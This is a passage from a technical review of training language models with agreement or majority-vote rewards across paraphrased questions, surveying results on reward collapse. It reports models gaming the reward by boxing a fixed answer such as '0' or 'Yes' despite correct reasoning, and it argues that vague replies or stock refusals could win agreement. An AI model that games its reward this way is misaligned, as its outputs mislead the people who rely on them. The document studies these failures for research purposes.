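Researchers had already debated whether consistency can identify truth before anyone used it as a reward across paraphrases. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activations without any gold answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to assign probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two statements while minimizing

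$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second stops it from giving 0.5 to everything. The method rests on the hope that few features of a model's activations other than truth have this consistent structure. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

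Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the condition is far too weak to single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss using any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It only has to set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for one group and do the reverse for the other. In practice, when they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the probe often tracked the added word rather than whether the review was positive. In another test, it tracked the stated opinion of a fictional character called Alice.

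The objection also applies to agreement rewards, because many different solutions can earn the maximum reward. Burns and colleagues' probe tends to find whichever consistent feature is most prominent in the activations. In agreement training, the starting probabilities largely determine which consistent answer the model settles on. Either method can work well if these conditions happen to favor the truth, but high consistency doesn't show that they did. Agreement rewards are riskier because a bad reward can train the correct answer out of the language model, whereas a bad probe leaves the model unchanged.

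### How wrong votes can still improve a model

Majority voting is often less dangerous than the analysis of a single question suggests. Training adds up the parameter changes from a whole batch of questions, so what a model learns from one question also affects its answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong pseudo-label does lasting damage only if many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

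To test this, they computed two updates from the same rollouts, one with majority-vote rewards and the other with gold answers. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates computed from separate halves of a batch differ, because each question also has its own effect on the direction. For Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.606 between two gold updates and 0.600 between a majority-vote update and a gold one. After correcting for this variation between questions, they estimated that the cosine between majority-vote and gold updates was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models.

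In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first training batch. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the updates from other questions outweighed the update from the wrong label.

Their formula shows when wrong labels cancel out. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the $B$ questions in a batch that have wrong labels, and let $R_\perp$ be the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the gold update. Then

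$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of a question's error and of its gold update. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far the errors, or the gold updates, of different questions point the same way. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, so that $\rho_e$ is 0, the misdirected part is 43% as large as the gold update with 32 questions and 22% with 256, and it keeps shrinking as the batch grows. If the errors are as well aligned as the gold updates, it is 35% with 256 questions and never falls below 30%.

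For Qwen3-4B, gold updates had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on questions with a wrong majority. The majority-vote errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about as small as those of a random reward.

Wilson and colleagues showed the difference more directly in an experiment with artificial errors. They compared flipping gold rewards at random with flipping them based on length, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. If each gold reward $r$ is flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, so the update shrinks but keeps its direction.

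| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Rewards that differ from gold | Estimated cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Match with one random rollout | 18.9% | 0.96 |

Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The last row is the closest to PS-GRPO, because when a rollout is rewarded for matching a random one, its average reward equals the frequency of its answer. This reward favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is right. Its direction differed slightly but measurably from gold.

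The result for length suggests a risk for PS-GRPO with long answers, because BLEU can give higher scores to the same stock phrases or the same answer length on every question, and these errors don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues did not test BLEU or paraphrases. Their argument should extend to votes across wordings as long as the wrong labels remain unrelated, but a paraphraser that often makes the same kind of mistake could make them correlated.

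Similar updates at each step did not produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same questions, once with majority votes and once with gold answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH500 had risen by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 points with gold answers. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority votes, but to 84.5% with gold answers. Training without labels therefore achieved most of the gold-answer gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in voting accuracy.

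Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH500 problems, none of which it was deliberately trained on. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. These results come from short runs with one model from the Qwen family, which is known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

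### Sampling noise and the early race between answers

For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact expression for the two sources of vote error. Let $B$ be 1 if the policy's more common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote of $m$ rollouts picks the less common answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is

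$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that a rollout is correct. More rollouts shrink $V$ but leave $B$ unchanged. If the more common answer is wrong on a quarter of the questions, the label error rate approaches 25% as $m$ grows. The paper derives this for one wording and for a training method other than GRPO, but the expression depends only on how the votes are cast.

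Adding a second wording can lower or raise that 25%, because it can change which answer is more common. In the two-answer model, it makes the correct answer more common when that answer's starting probabilities are 0.4 under the first wording and 0.7 under the second, but makes the wrong answer more common when they are 0.6 and 0.3. Paraphrases help overall only if the first kind of change happens on more questions than the second.

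Noise matters most when two answers start close together. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculated the chance that the answer in second place overtakes the leader. Each vote makes its winner slightly more likely, which gives that answer a better chance in the next vote. A little luck in the first few votes can therefore decide the outcome, while the same luck later on has almost no effect. If every answer has its own logit (a score that the model converts into a probability), then for small training steps

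$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two logits, $\eta$ is the effective step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. If the fraction is 0, the runner-up wins half the time. If it is 1, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter doubles the fraction and reduces this chance to 2.3%. Smaller steps thus make the result follow the model's initial preference more closely, which helps only when that preference is right.

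In a real network, raising one answer's logit also moves the others. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this, they had to assume steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones to match what happened. So before training, they measured how the logits would affect each other, and used the measurements to simulate the training. They tested the forecasts on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 ten-option questions for each. In five held-out settings, the forecasts' mean squared error was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

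When Hwang and colleagues continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, the winning answer didn't change on any of the 1,792 questions where one had reached a probability of 95%. For one of the three models, the most probable answer at the start was wrong and the second most probable was right on 113 of the 500 questions. On such questions, the correct answer's best chance of winning is to get ahead by luck early in training.

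The initial leader won 83% of the time when each question was trained separately, but only 68% when 64 questions were trained together with shared parameters. Questions that settled early pushed the others towards their own winning letters. A push towards one letter, such as B, is an error that many questions can share, so the cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe would not remove it. If the push became strong enough, the model could end up answering every question with the same letter.

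Hwang and colleagues studied single-letter answers to one wording, without long reasoning, a KL penalty or clipping. With two wordings, the outcome should also be uncertain when the starting probabilities $p$ and $q$ add up to nearly 1, since a few chance matches could then push the sum to either side of 1. Hwang and colleagues' formula can't give the odds in that case, because the two wordings have separate votes that affect each other.

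### The window in which correct answers disappear

Correct answers can also disappear early when answers are longer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked how three models performed on individual math problems as they trained on their own majority votes. It counted a problem as learned if the model went from failing to solving it, and as degraded if the model could solve it at first but later became less accurate on it. The table gives the results for MATH500.

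| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% in the same experiments, because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The 52.1% score also suggests that "degraded" includes problems the model still sometimes got right. If it had been always wrong on 53.8% of the problems, it couldn't have scored above 46.2%, unless the score came from an earlier point in training.

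On the problems that Llama stopped solving or never solved reliably, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. The simplified model can't explain this decline because it predicts that a majority answer will keep its majority. Sampling noise and the effects of training on other questions are plausible causes. The decline also looks more typical than it was because these problems were selected by their outcomes.

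The paper proposes the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, as a warning sign that needs no gold answers. The flip rate rose early in training, while no answer yet dominated, and then dropped before accuracy visibly fell. For Llama on MATH500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped. But a low flip rate alone is ambiguous, because votes also stop changing when a model settles on the correct answer.

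Differences in training may explain why these findings seem to contradict the repairs that Wilson and colleagues observed. They used large batches of 256 varied questions for only 20 steps and tested the model on other problems, while the extinction-window experiments trained repeatedly on small, fixed test sets. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can build up when training revisits the same questions. They estimate that the shared signal in Qwen3-4B begins to dominate at about 50 questions, and an AIME test has only 30. The model matters too, since Qwen3-4B, the closest to the one they trained, lost almost nothing on MATH500.

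Both the flip rate and the extinction window come from training on one wording. A result from Self-Harmony suggests that a second wording would also make the most difference early on. Wang and colleagues applied the harmonic mean and the summed vote to the same rollouts throughout training. Labels chosen with the harmonic mean were more accurate at first, but this advantage disappeared as the model became more confident. They see this as a sign that training had stabilized the model, but the two rules would also agree if the model had settled on the same wrong answer under both wordings.

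## How models earn full agreement with wrong or empty answers

Any fixed answer earns the full agreement reward, so a model can maximize it by giving one reply to every question. Researchers have seen models learn to answer "0" to mathematics and science questions, and one learn to answer "Yes" to medical questions. A model can also settle on a different wrong answer for each question, which is harder to notice. In open-ended tasks, it could agree with itself by giving vague replies or refusing to answer.

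### One number for every question

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 physics, chemistry and biology questions, with majority votes over 16 rollouts as the only source of reward. Test accuracy rose at first but collapsed after 500 training steps.

The paper prints two rollouts from step 846. One question asks how to make a sucrose solution of a given strength with 100 g of water. The model correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance $k\omega$. The model correctly derived $\tau_0/k$ and again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because the other rollouts for each question also ended in 0.

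The questions were not too hard for the model, because Rahman and colleagues had discarded every question it got wrong in all 16 attempts before training, along with those it always got right. An appendix describes a similar jump in reward and fall in accuracy for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on far more mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues found the same fixed answer in mathematics. The question in their case study asks for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is the simplest form of

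$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3}}}$$

A model trained on majority votes simplified an expression to 109/33 and added the numerator and denominator to get the correct answer, 142. Its next sentence gave $m+n$ as 0. The grading program reads only the final answer, which the model puts in a box, so the contradiction did not lower the model's reward.

Majority-vote training on DAPO-14k eventually reduced Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 from 73.4% to 2.8%. The same collapse had very different effects on other tests.

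| Test | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.1% | 4.9% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 1.4% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| CRUX (working out what programs do) | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 51.1% | 50.2% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to put a fixed answer in the box and kept most of its ability to reason. The programming tests and MMLU-Pro don't take their answers from a box, so this habit hardly affected its scores on them. A developer who trained the model on mathematics and tested it only on programming and general knowledge would therefore have missed the collapse.

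Two other methods in the same comparison did more widespread damage. They rewarded the model for confidence in its own words rather than for agreement with other rollouts. Models trained this way eventually repeated phrases such as "Simplify the next fraction" until they reached the length limit. After this collapse, Qwen3-4B scored below 30% on MMLU-Pro with both methods, down from about 50%.

Majority voting can also damage the reasoning. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a model that collapsed and then responded to almost any prompt with nearly random text followed by the same template answer. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at about the time that accuracy on held-out questions collapsed.

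A single answer may start to spread on hard questions. Suppose the eight rollouts for a hard question give 0 twice and six other answers once each. The answer 0 wins the vote, so its two rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73 and the others each get −0.58. On the next hard question, the scattered errors will be different numbers, but 0 could easily appear twice again because it is a common answer in mathematics. The updates from these questions all push the model towards 0, unlike the unrelated errors that Wilson and colleagues found to cancel out. They can also push it towards 0 on questions it used to get right. This account fits the records that Zhang and colleagues kept of two smaller Qwen models, whose majority votes peaked in accuracy early and then became much less accurate, particularly on questions above the easiest of the MATH dataset's five levels.

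Using several wordings doesn't remove the incentive, because 0 matches 0 under all of them. Co-rewarding-I also collapsed on DAPO-14k.

### "Yes" to every question about an X-ray

In medicine, the collapse happened during training on paraphrases. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, worked with MedGemma-4B, a Google model that can answer questions about medical images. They asked it yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, and rephrasing changed its answer to 14.6% of the 158 test questions. They first tried to fix this by training the model to give the same probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for both wordings of a question. Their loss was

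$$L = \tfrac12\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\,\|\,P)\big]$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the model's answer distributions for the original question and its paraphrase. Unlike the KL penalty in GRPO, this loss involves no reference model.

During the first pass through the training data, the model began to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Its answers no longer depended on the wording, but its accuracy fell from 84.2% before training to 50%, the same as chance, because "Yes" was the correct answer to 79 of the 158 test questions.

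Rewriting the loss shows why a fixed answer is so attractive. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the probabilities of "Yes" under the two wordings, and let $m$ and $m'$ be the corresponding log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. The loss then simplifies to

$$L = \tfrac12\,(p-p')(m-m')$$

A model can reduce the loss without becoming less sensitive to wording, by favouring one answer more strongly for both phrasings. For one X-ray in the paper, the log-odds of "Yes" were 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", which gives a loss of 3.05. Adding 5 to both values reduces the loss to 0.06. The gap between the log-odds is unchanged, but both probabilities of "Yes" are now close to 1, so the model answers "Yes" to both questions. Subtracting a large enough number from both values would also reduce the loss, by making both answers "No".

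In this supervised training, Sadanandan and Behzadan computed the loss directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling rollouts or assigning rewards. The collapse therefore shows a flaw in agreement as an objective, not in reinforcement learning. BERT's accuracy had also fallen sharply when Elazar and colleagues trained it only for agreement. When Sadanandan and Behzadan added a term for correct answers to the loss, MedGemma's accuracy stayed above 80%.

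Agreement-only training doesn't always cause collapse. Hamman and colleagues saw none when they trained a model on TriviaQA with agreement as the only reward, and they suggest that short answers leave little room for generic ones. Even if they're right, a model can still settle on one fixed short answer, as the collapses to "0" and "Yes" show.

### A different wrong answer for each question

If a model answers "0" to everything, anyone who reads its answers to a few unrelated questions will notice. A model that gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a question looks normal, because its answers still vary from question to question and its average accuracy may well have improved.

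Suppose a model trains on 100 questions. On each of 70 questions, it gives the correct answer 70% of the time. On each of the other 30, it usually gives the same wrong answer, and gives the correct one 20% of the time.

| | Before training | Settles on its most common answer to each question | Answers "0" to every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Partial | Complete | Complete |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 70% | Near 0% |
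| Questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts | 99% | 70% | Near 0% |

In the middle column, average accuracy has risen by 15 points, but the model can no longer answer 30 questions that it used to get right some of the time. Comparing its answers to different questions wouldn't reveal these errors, and neither would rewording them if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. A developer could find the errors by checking against gold answers, or by testing whether any of many attempts at a question is still correct. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild version of this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on AMC.

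In a related experiment, Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 questions with gold answers and, for a chosen share of them, rewarded each model for its most common wrong answer instead of the gold one. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did nearly as well on test questions as with clean labels. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama-3.2-3B did worse in mathematics once half the labels were wrong, but its training reward rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong labels, so a developer couldn't have told from the reward how many of the rewarded answers were false. These labels stayed fixed, whereas votes can change during training, so the experiment doesn't show how often voting produces such errors.

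Training on majority votes can increase agreement without making answers more accurate. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on AIME 2024, once with gold answers and once with majority votes. The share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy did not improve to match. Wilson and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's votes became steadily more concentrated while the accuracy of its majority answers to the training questions stayed flat. The share of rollouts from which the program could extract an answer also fell, from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20.

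*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that continue to learn at test time, explains how an error on one question can persist without growing into a wider collapse. Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. The best policy for a question is then

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

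where $r(a)$ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other. This policy depends only on the reference model and on which answer has the majority. Once training has reached it, further updates change nothing unless the majority changes. *SIMIT* concludes that voting suppresses a correct minority answer, but that more updates alone don't make the collapse worse.

The correct answer loses more probability when $\beta$ is smaller. If the reference model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40%, the correct answer falls to about 20% at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Hamman and colleagues used for long answers, it falls to about one in a billion, so a stable error hurts accuracy on that question as much as a complete collapse would. The calculation covers one question at a time and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it doesn't rule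 out one answer spreading to other questions.

### Answers that agree because they contain little

In open-ended tasks, a model can increase agreement by leaving out details. Suppose a bank's customers ask in different ways how to close a savings account. Each full answer names a form, a fee and a waiting period, and each detail has an independent 80% chance of being the same in another answer. Two full answers then match on all three details only 51% of the time. If the model instead answers every customer with "Please contact customer service" or "I can't help with that", its answers always match.

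A vague reply doesn't win automatically, because it earns little while the other rollouts are detailed. Let $s$ be the share of rollouts for other wordings that give the same vague reply. Let $c$ be the average similarity between two detailed answers, and $d$ the similarity between a detailed answer and the vague one. The vague reply earns $s + (1-s)d$ and a detailed answer earns $(1-s)c + sd$, so the vague reply earns more when

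$$s > \frac{c-d}{1+c-2d}$$

If detailed answers have a similarity of $c = 0.6$ to each other and $d = 0.05$ to the vague reply, this threshold is 37%. Training makes the vague reply more common if the model already gives it more often than that, and less common otherwise. But long answers are rarely that similar. With $c = 0.15$, about the word overlap that Hamman and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, and the same $d$, the threshold falls to about 10%. A model that already gives a stock refusal to one prompt in eight could then learn to refuse more often. The KL penalty would do little to stop this, since the reference model gives the same refusal.

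Retrieval could add to the pressure. The documents retrieved for two wordings of an ELI5 question overlapped by only 27% on average (shared documents divided by all distinct documents retrieved). If a correct detail appears only in the documents for one wording, an answer that includes it will match the others less well. Hamman and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the reward favours content that several sets of documents support and filters out noise. But the reward can also filter out true details and leave only general statements. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding agreement may reduce legitimate variety, such as different valid perspectives on a question.

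If the documents don't contain the answer, "I don't know" is better than an invented answer. But an agreement reward gives a justified refusal and an unhelpful one the same score if both are equally common.

None of the studies cited here shows a model starting to give vague advice or refuse under an agreement reward, so the evidence for this risk is limited to constructed examples like these. The closest finding is in mathematics, where Zhang and colleagues found that training with majority voting made answers much shorter, while training on gold answers made them longer. This doesn't show that advice would become vaguer, since a calculation can be shorter without being vague.

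The PS-GRPO results are somewhat reassuring. Judged accuracy on ELI5 rose from 74% to 78%, which would be surprising if the answers had become useless. But the judge assessed whether each answer was factually correct, and "It depends on several factors" may pass that test. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, rose from 21.9 to 24.2 on ELI5 but fell from 26.9 to 23.5 on Natural Questions. The fall could mean that the answers lost content, or only that they used different words. ROUGE is a poor measure of quality here, since training with GRPO to match the reference answers raised it to 37.4 on Natural Questions while judged accuracy was only 52%.

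### Warning signs during training

Hamman and colleagues recommend watching for several signs of collapse when no gold answers are available:

- Word overlap between answers rises while their agreement in content, or their judged accuracy, falls.
- Answers become shorter or less varied. One measure of variety is distinct-n, the share of sequences of $n$ words that are different from each other.
- The KL divergence from the reference model grows quickly.

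They illustrate the first sign with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, where each wording retrieved its own documents.

| Training | Word overlap | Agreement in content | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 53.2% | 61% |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 37.1% | 36.2% | 22% |
| PS-GRPO | 22.8% | 59.3% | 59% |

The supervised model learned to write answers that used similar words but often contradicted each other and were usually wrong. It was trained to copy reference answers, not to agree with itself, so this is not an example of an agreement reward failing. PS-GRPO did not collapse in these experiments, so the warning signs have not been tested on the kind of failure they are meant to detect.

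The known collapses suggest that some of the signs would not reveal a collapse. When a model answers "Yes" to everything, word overlap and agreement in content rise together, and the answers are no shorter than before. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues describe, the model writes random text before a template answer. This makes its text more varied, so distinct-n would probably rise. A shared refusal would also increase both kinds of agreement. Accuracy fell in every observed collapse, but measuring it requires gold answers or a reliable judge.

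A rapid rise in the agreement reward can be another warning. Rahman and colleagues, Shafayat and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all saw it jump or quickly reach its maximum in runs that collapsed, whereas the reward for matching gold answers rose gradually in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. This sign takes no extra work to monitor, but it is ambiguous because agreement also rises quickly when a model becomes reliably correct on easy questions. A developer can check for the worst case without gold answers by counting how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions. For example, if most answers to a varied set of mathematics problems are "0", something has gone wrong.

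### Testing for stock answers on another dataset

Hamman and colleagues also tested whether PS-GRPO had taught their models a set of safe stock answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset of long-answer questions and tested it on another. They reasoned that a model that had learned stock answers would give them to the new questions too, where they would be wrong, so accuracy would fall sharply while consistency stayed high.

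| Tested on | Trained on | Judged accuracy | Agreement in content, separate documents | Agreement in content, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | No training | 74% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| ELI5 | ELI5 | 78% | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| ELI5 | Natural Questions | 74% | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| Natural Questions | No training | 61% | 53.2% | 68.2% |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 59% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
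| Natural Questions | ELI5 | 57% | 56.8% | 72.1% |

The model trained on Natural Questions was as accurate on ELI5 as the untrained model, and the model trained on ELI5 lost only four points of accuracy on Natural Questions. Both kept roughly half or more of the gain in agreement that came from training on the test dataset itself. These results are good evidence that the models had not learned to give a fixed factual answer like "0" or "Yes", which would have been wrong on almost every new question.

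The test is much worse at detecting replies vague enough to fit any question. "Experts disagree about this" is about as true of questions in one general-knowledge dataset as in another, so a judge that accepts it on ELI5 may also accept it on Natural Questions. Accuracy would then not fall and agreement would rise on both datasets, as in the table. Counting refusals and specific claims per answer before and after training would be a more direct test, but Hamman and colleagues' tables report only accuracy and agreement for these models.

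## Effects on factual accuracy, and what a consistent error costs

PS-GRPO made models more consistent on every dataset Hamman and colleagues tested. Its effect on accuracy is less clear, because it depends on how they scored the answers and whether the reward included gold answers. Training for consistency can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer across paraphrases.

### Results when the reward included gold answers

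For short factual questions, Hamman and colleagues added a reward for matching the gold answer. They tested two models on four datasets, including 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They scored answers by exact match, which requires the gold answer and nothing else, and by a looser measure that accepts any answer containing it. The table gives percentages before and after training.

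| Model and dataset | Exact match | Contains gold answer | Agreement in content, separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 56 → 77 | 74 → 83 | 77.8 → 91.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 37 → 45 | 42 → 48 | 62.5 → 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 8 → 23 | 12 → 25 | 48.2 → 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2Wiki | 28 → 39 | 37 → 40 | 65.5 → 77.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 42 → 60 | 58 → 68 | 73.0 → 81.8 |
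| Qwen-2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 20 → 36 | 37 → 38 | 63.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, MuSiQue | 4 → 27 | 9 → 28 | 49.5 → 70.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, 2Wiki | 13 → 37 | 36 → 37 | 62.6 → 76.6 |

Llama's exact-match score on TriviaQA rose by 21 points, but its score on a looser measure, the share of answers that contain the gold answer, rose by only nine. Before training, many of its answers were evidently right but phrased differently, like "The capital is Canberra" where the gold answer is "Canberra". Over all eight rows, exact match rose by 17 points on average and the looser measure by about eight. On HotpotQA and 2Wiki, Qwen gained 16 and 24 points in exact match but only one point on the looser measure, so most of that improvement probably came from changes in how it formatted its answers. The looser measure is also biased, because it accepts a long answer that mentions the right name among several wrong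 ones. The true gains probably lie between the two measures.

These results alone don't show what the agreement reward contributed, because the gold answers could account for all of the improvement. Hamman and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama directly on the gold answers. PS-GRPO beat the fine-tuned model in exact match by 5.3 points on HotpotQA, one point on MuSiQue and six on 2Wiki. With Qwen, the two methods tied on 2Wiki. With Llama, PS-GRPO's lead was far larger on TriviaQA, but only because fine-tuning had cut the exact-match score from 56% to 24%, which makes that comparison a poor test of PS-GRPO. The looser measure also fell, from 74% to 29%, so the fine-tuned model was giving wrong answers, not just badly formatted ones.

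### What agreement adds to gold answers

In one experiment, Hamman and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA with each reward alone and with both together. They again used token F1 as the gold-answer reward.

| Reward | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains gold answer | Agreement in content, separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
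| Gold answers only | 54.0% | 56.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Hamman and colleagues cite the rise from 42.0% to 51.5% as evidence that agreement alone improves accuracy. But the share of answers containing the gold answer rose by only one point. This suggests that the model mainly learned to write its answers in a standard form, which is useful but doesn't add knowledge. The run also had some indirect help from gold answers, since the paraphraser had access to them.

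The combined reward gives better evidence for rewarding agreement. It beat the gold-answer reward alone by 6 to 10 points on all three measures of accuracy, including token F1, which the gold-only run had trained for directly. Adding an agreement reward therefore seems useful when gold answers are available, at least for this model and dataset.

### Long answers without gold answers

For long-answer questions, Hamman and colleagues rewarded only agreement. The table again gives percentages before and after training, with ROUGE scores measuring word overlap with the reference answers.

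| Model and dataset | Judged accuracy | ROUGE | Agreement in content, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 74 → 78 | 21.9 → 24.2 | 74.2 → 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 61 → 59 | 26.9 → 23.5 | 68.2 → 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, ELI5 | 38 → 58 | 22.1 → 22.6 | 62.3 → 67.5 |

Hamman and colleagues don't report how many questions they tested. In their paper's checklist, they answer that error bars do not apply to their experiments. Every judged accuracy in the table is a whole percentage, as are most of Llama's other accuracy scores. This would fit test sets of about 100 questions each.

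If each benchmark score comes from 100 questions, the four-point gain on ELI5 is a net change of four answers, and the two-point loss on Natural Questions is a net change of two. A single score near 60% would have a standard error of 4.9 points. Testing both versions of a model on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but still too imprecise to distinguish either change from chance. Even if four answers improved and none got worse, a sign test would give p = 0.125. If two got worse and none improved, it would give p = 0.5. Hamman and colleagues would need about 2,000 questions to reduce the standard error of the difference to one point, assuming that training changes the judge's verdict on one question in five.

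Accuracy in their other runs on Natural Questions varies by as much. When they changed how the trained model picks its next word, judged accuracy ranged from 57% to 60%. It rose to 61% when they gave the model 15 documents per question instead of five. It is fair to conclude that agreement training caused no large change in Llama's accuracy on either dataset, though it could still have caused a loss of several points on Natural Questions.

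Some of the larger differences are unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions, Llama's 21-point gain in exact match on TriviaQA and Qwen's 20-point gain on ELI5 would each be about three standard errors. But the untrained Qwen had already reached 52% on ELI5 when Hamman and colleagues sampled its answers at temperature 0.5, which leaves only six points that training might explain. The rise in consistency is the most reliable result because it appears with both models on every dataset.

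### Why accuracy might rise

Hamman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains in accuracy. The first is data augmentation. Image classifiers become more accurate when they train on cropped and flipped copies of each photograph, and a language model may learn to ignore wording when it trains on several versions of each question. The second is that agreement filters out hallucinations, which are less likely to recur across wordings.

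Augmentation alone doesn't explain the TriviaQA gain well. The gold-only run appears to have used the same paraphrases as the combined run. If so, it already had the benefit of varied wording, and the combined run's six extra points in exact match would have to come from comparing answers across wordings. In the Co-rewarding experiments on GSM8K math problems, by contrast, extra wordings accounted for nearly all of Qwen3-8B's gain over ordinary majority voting.

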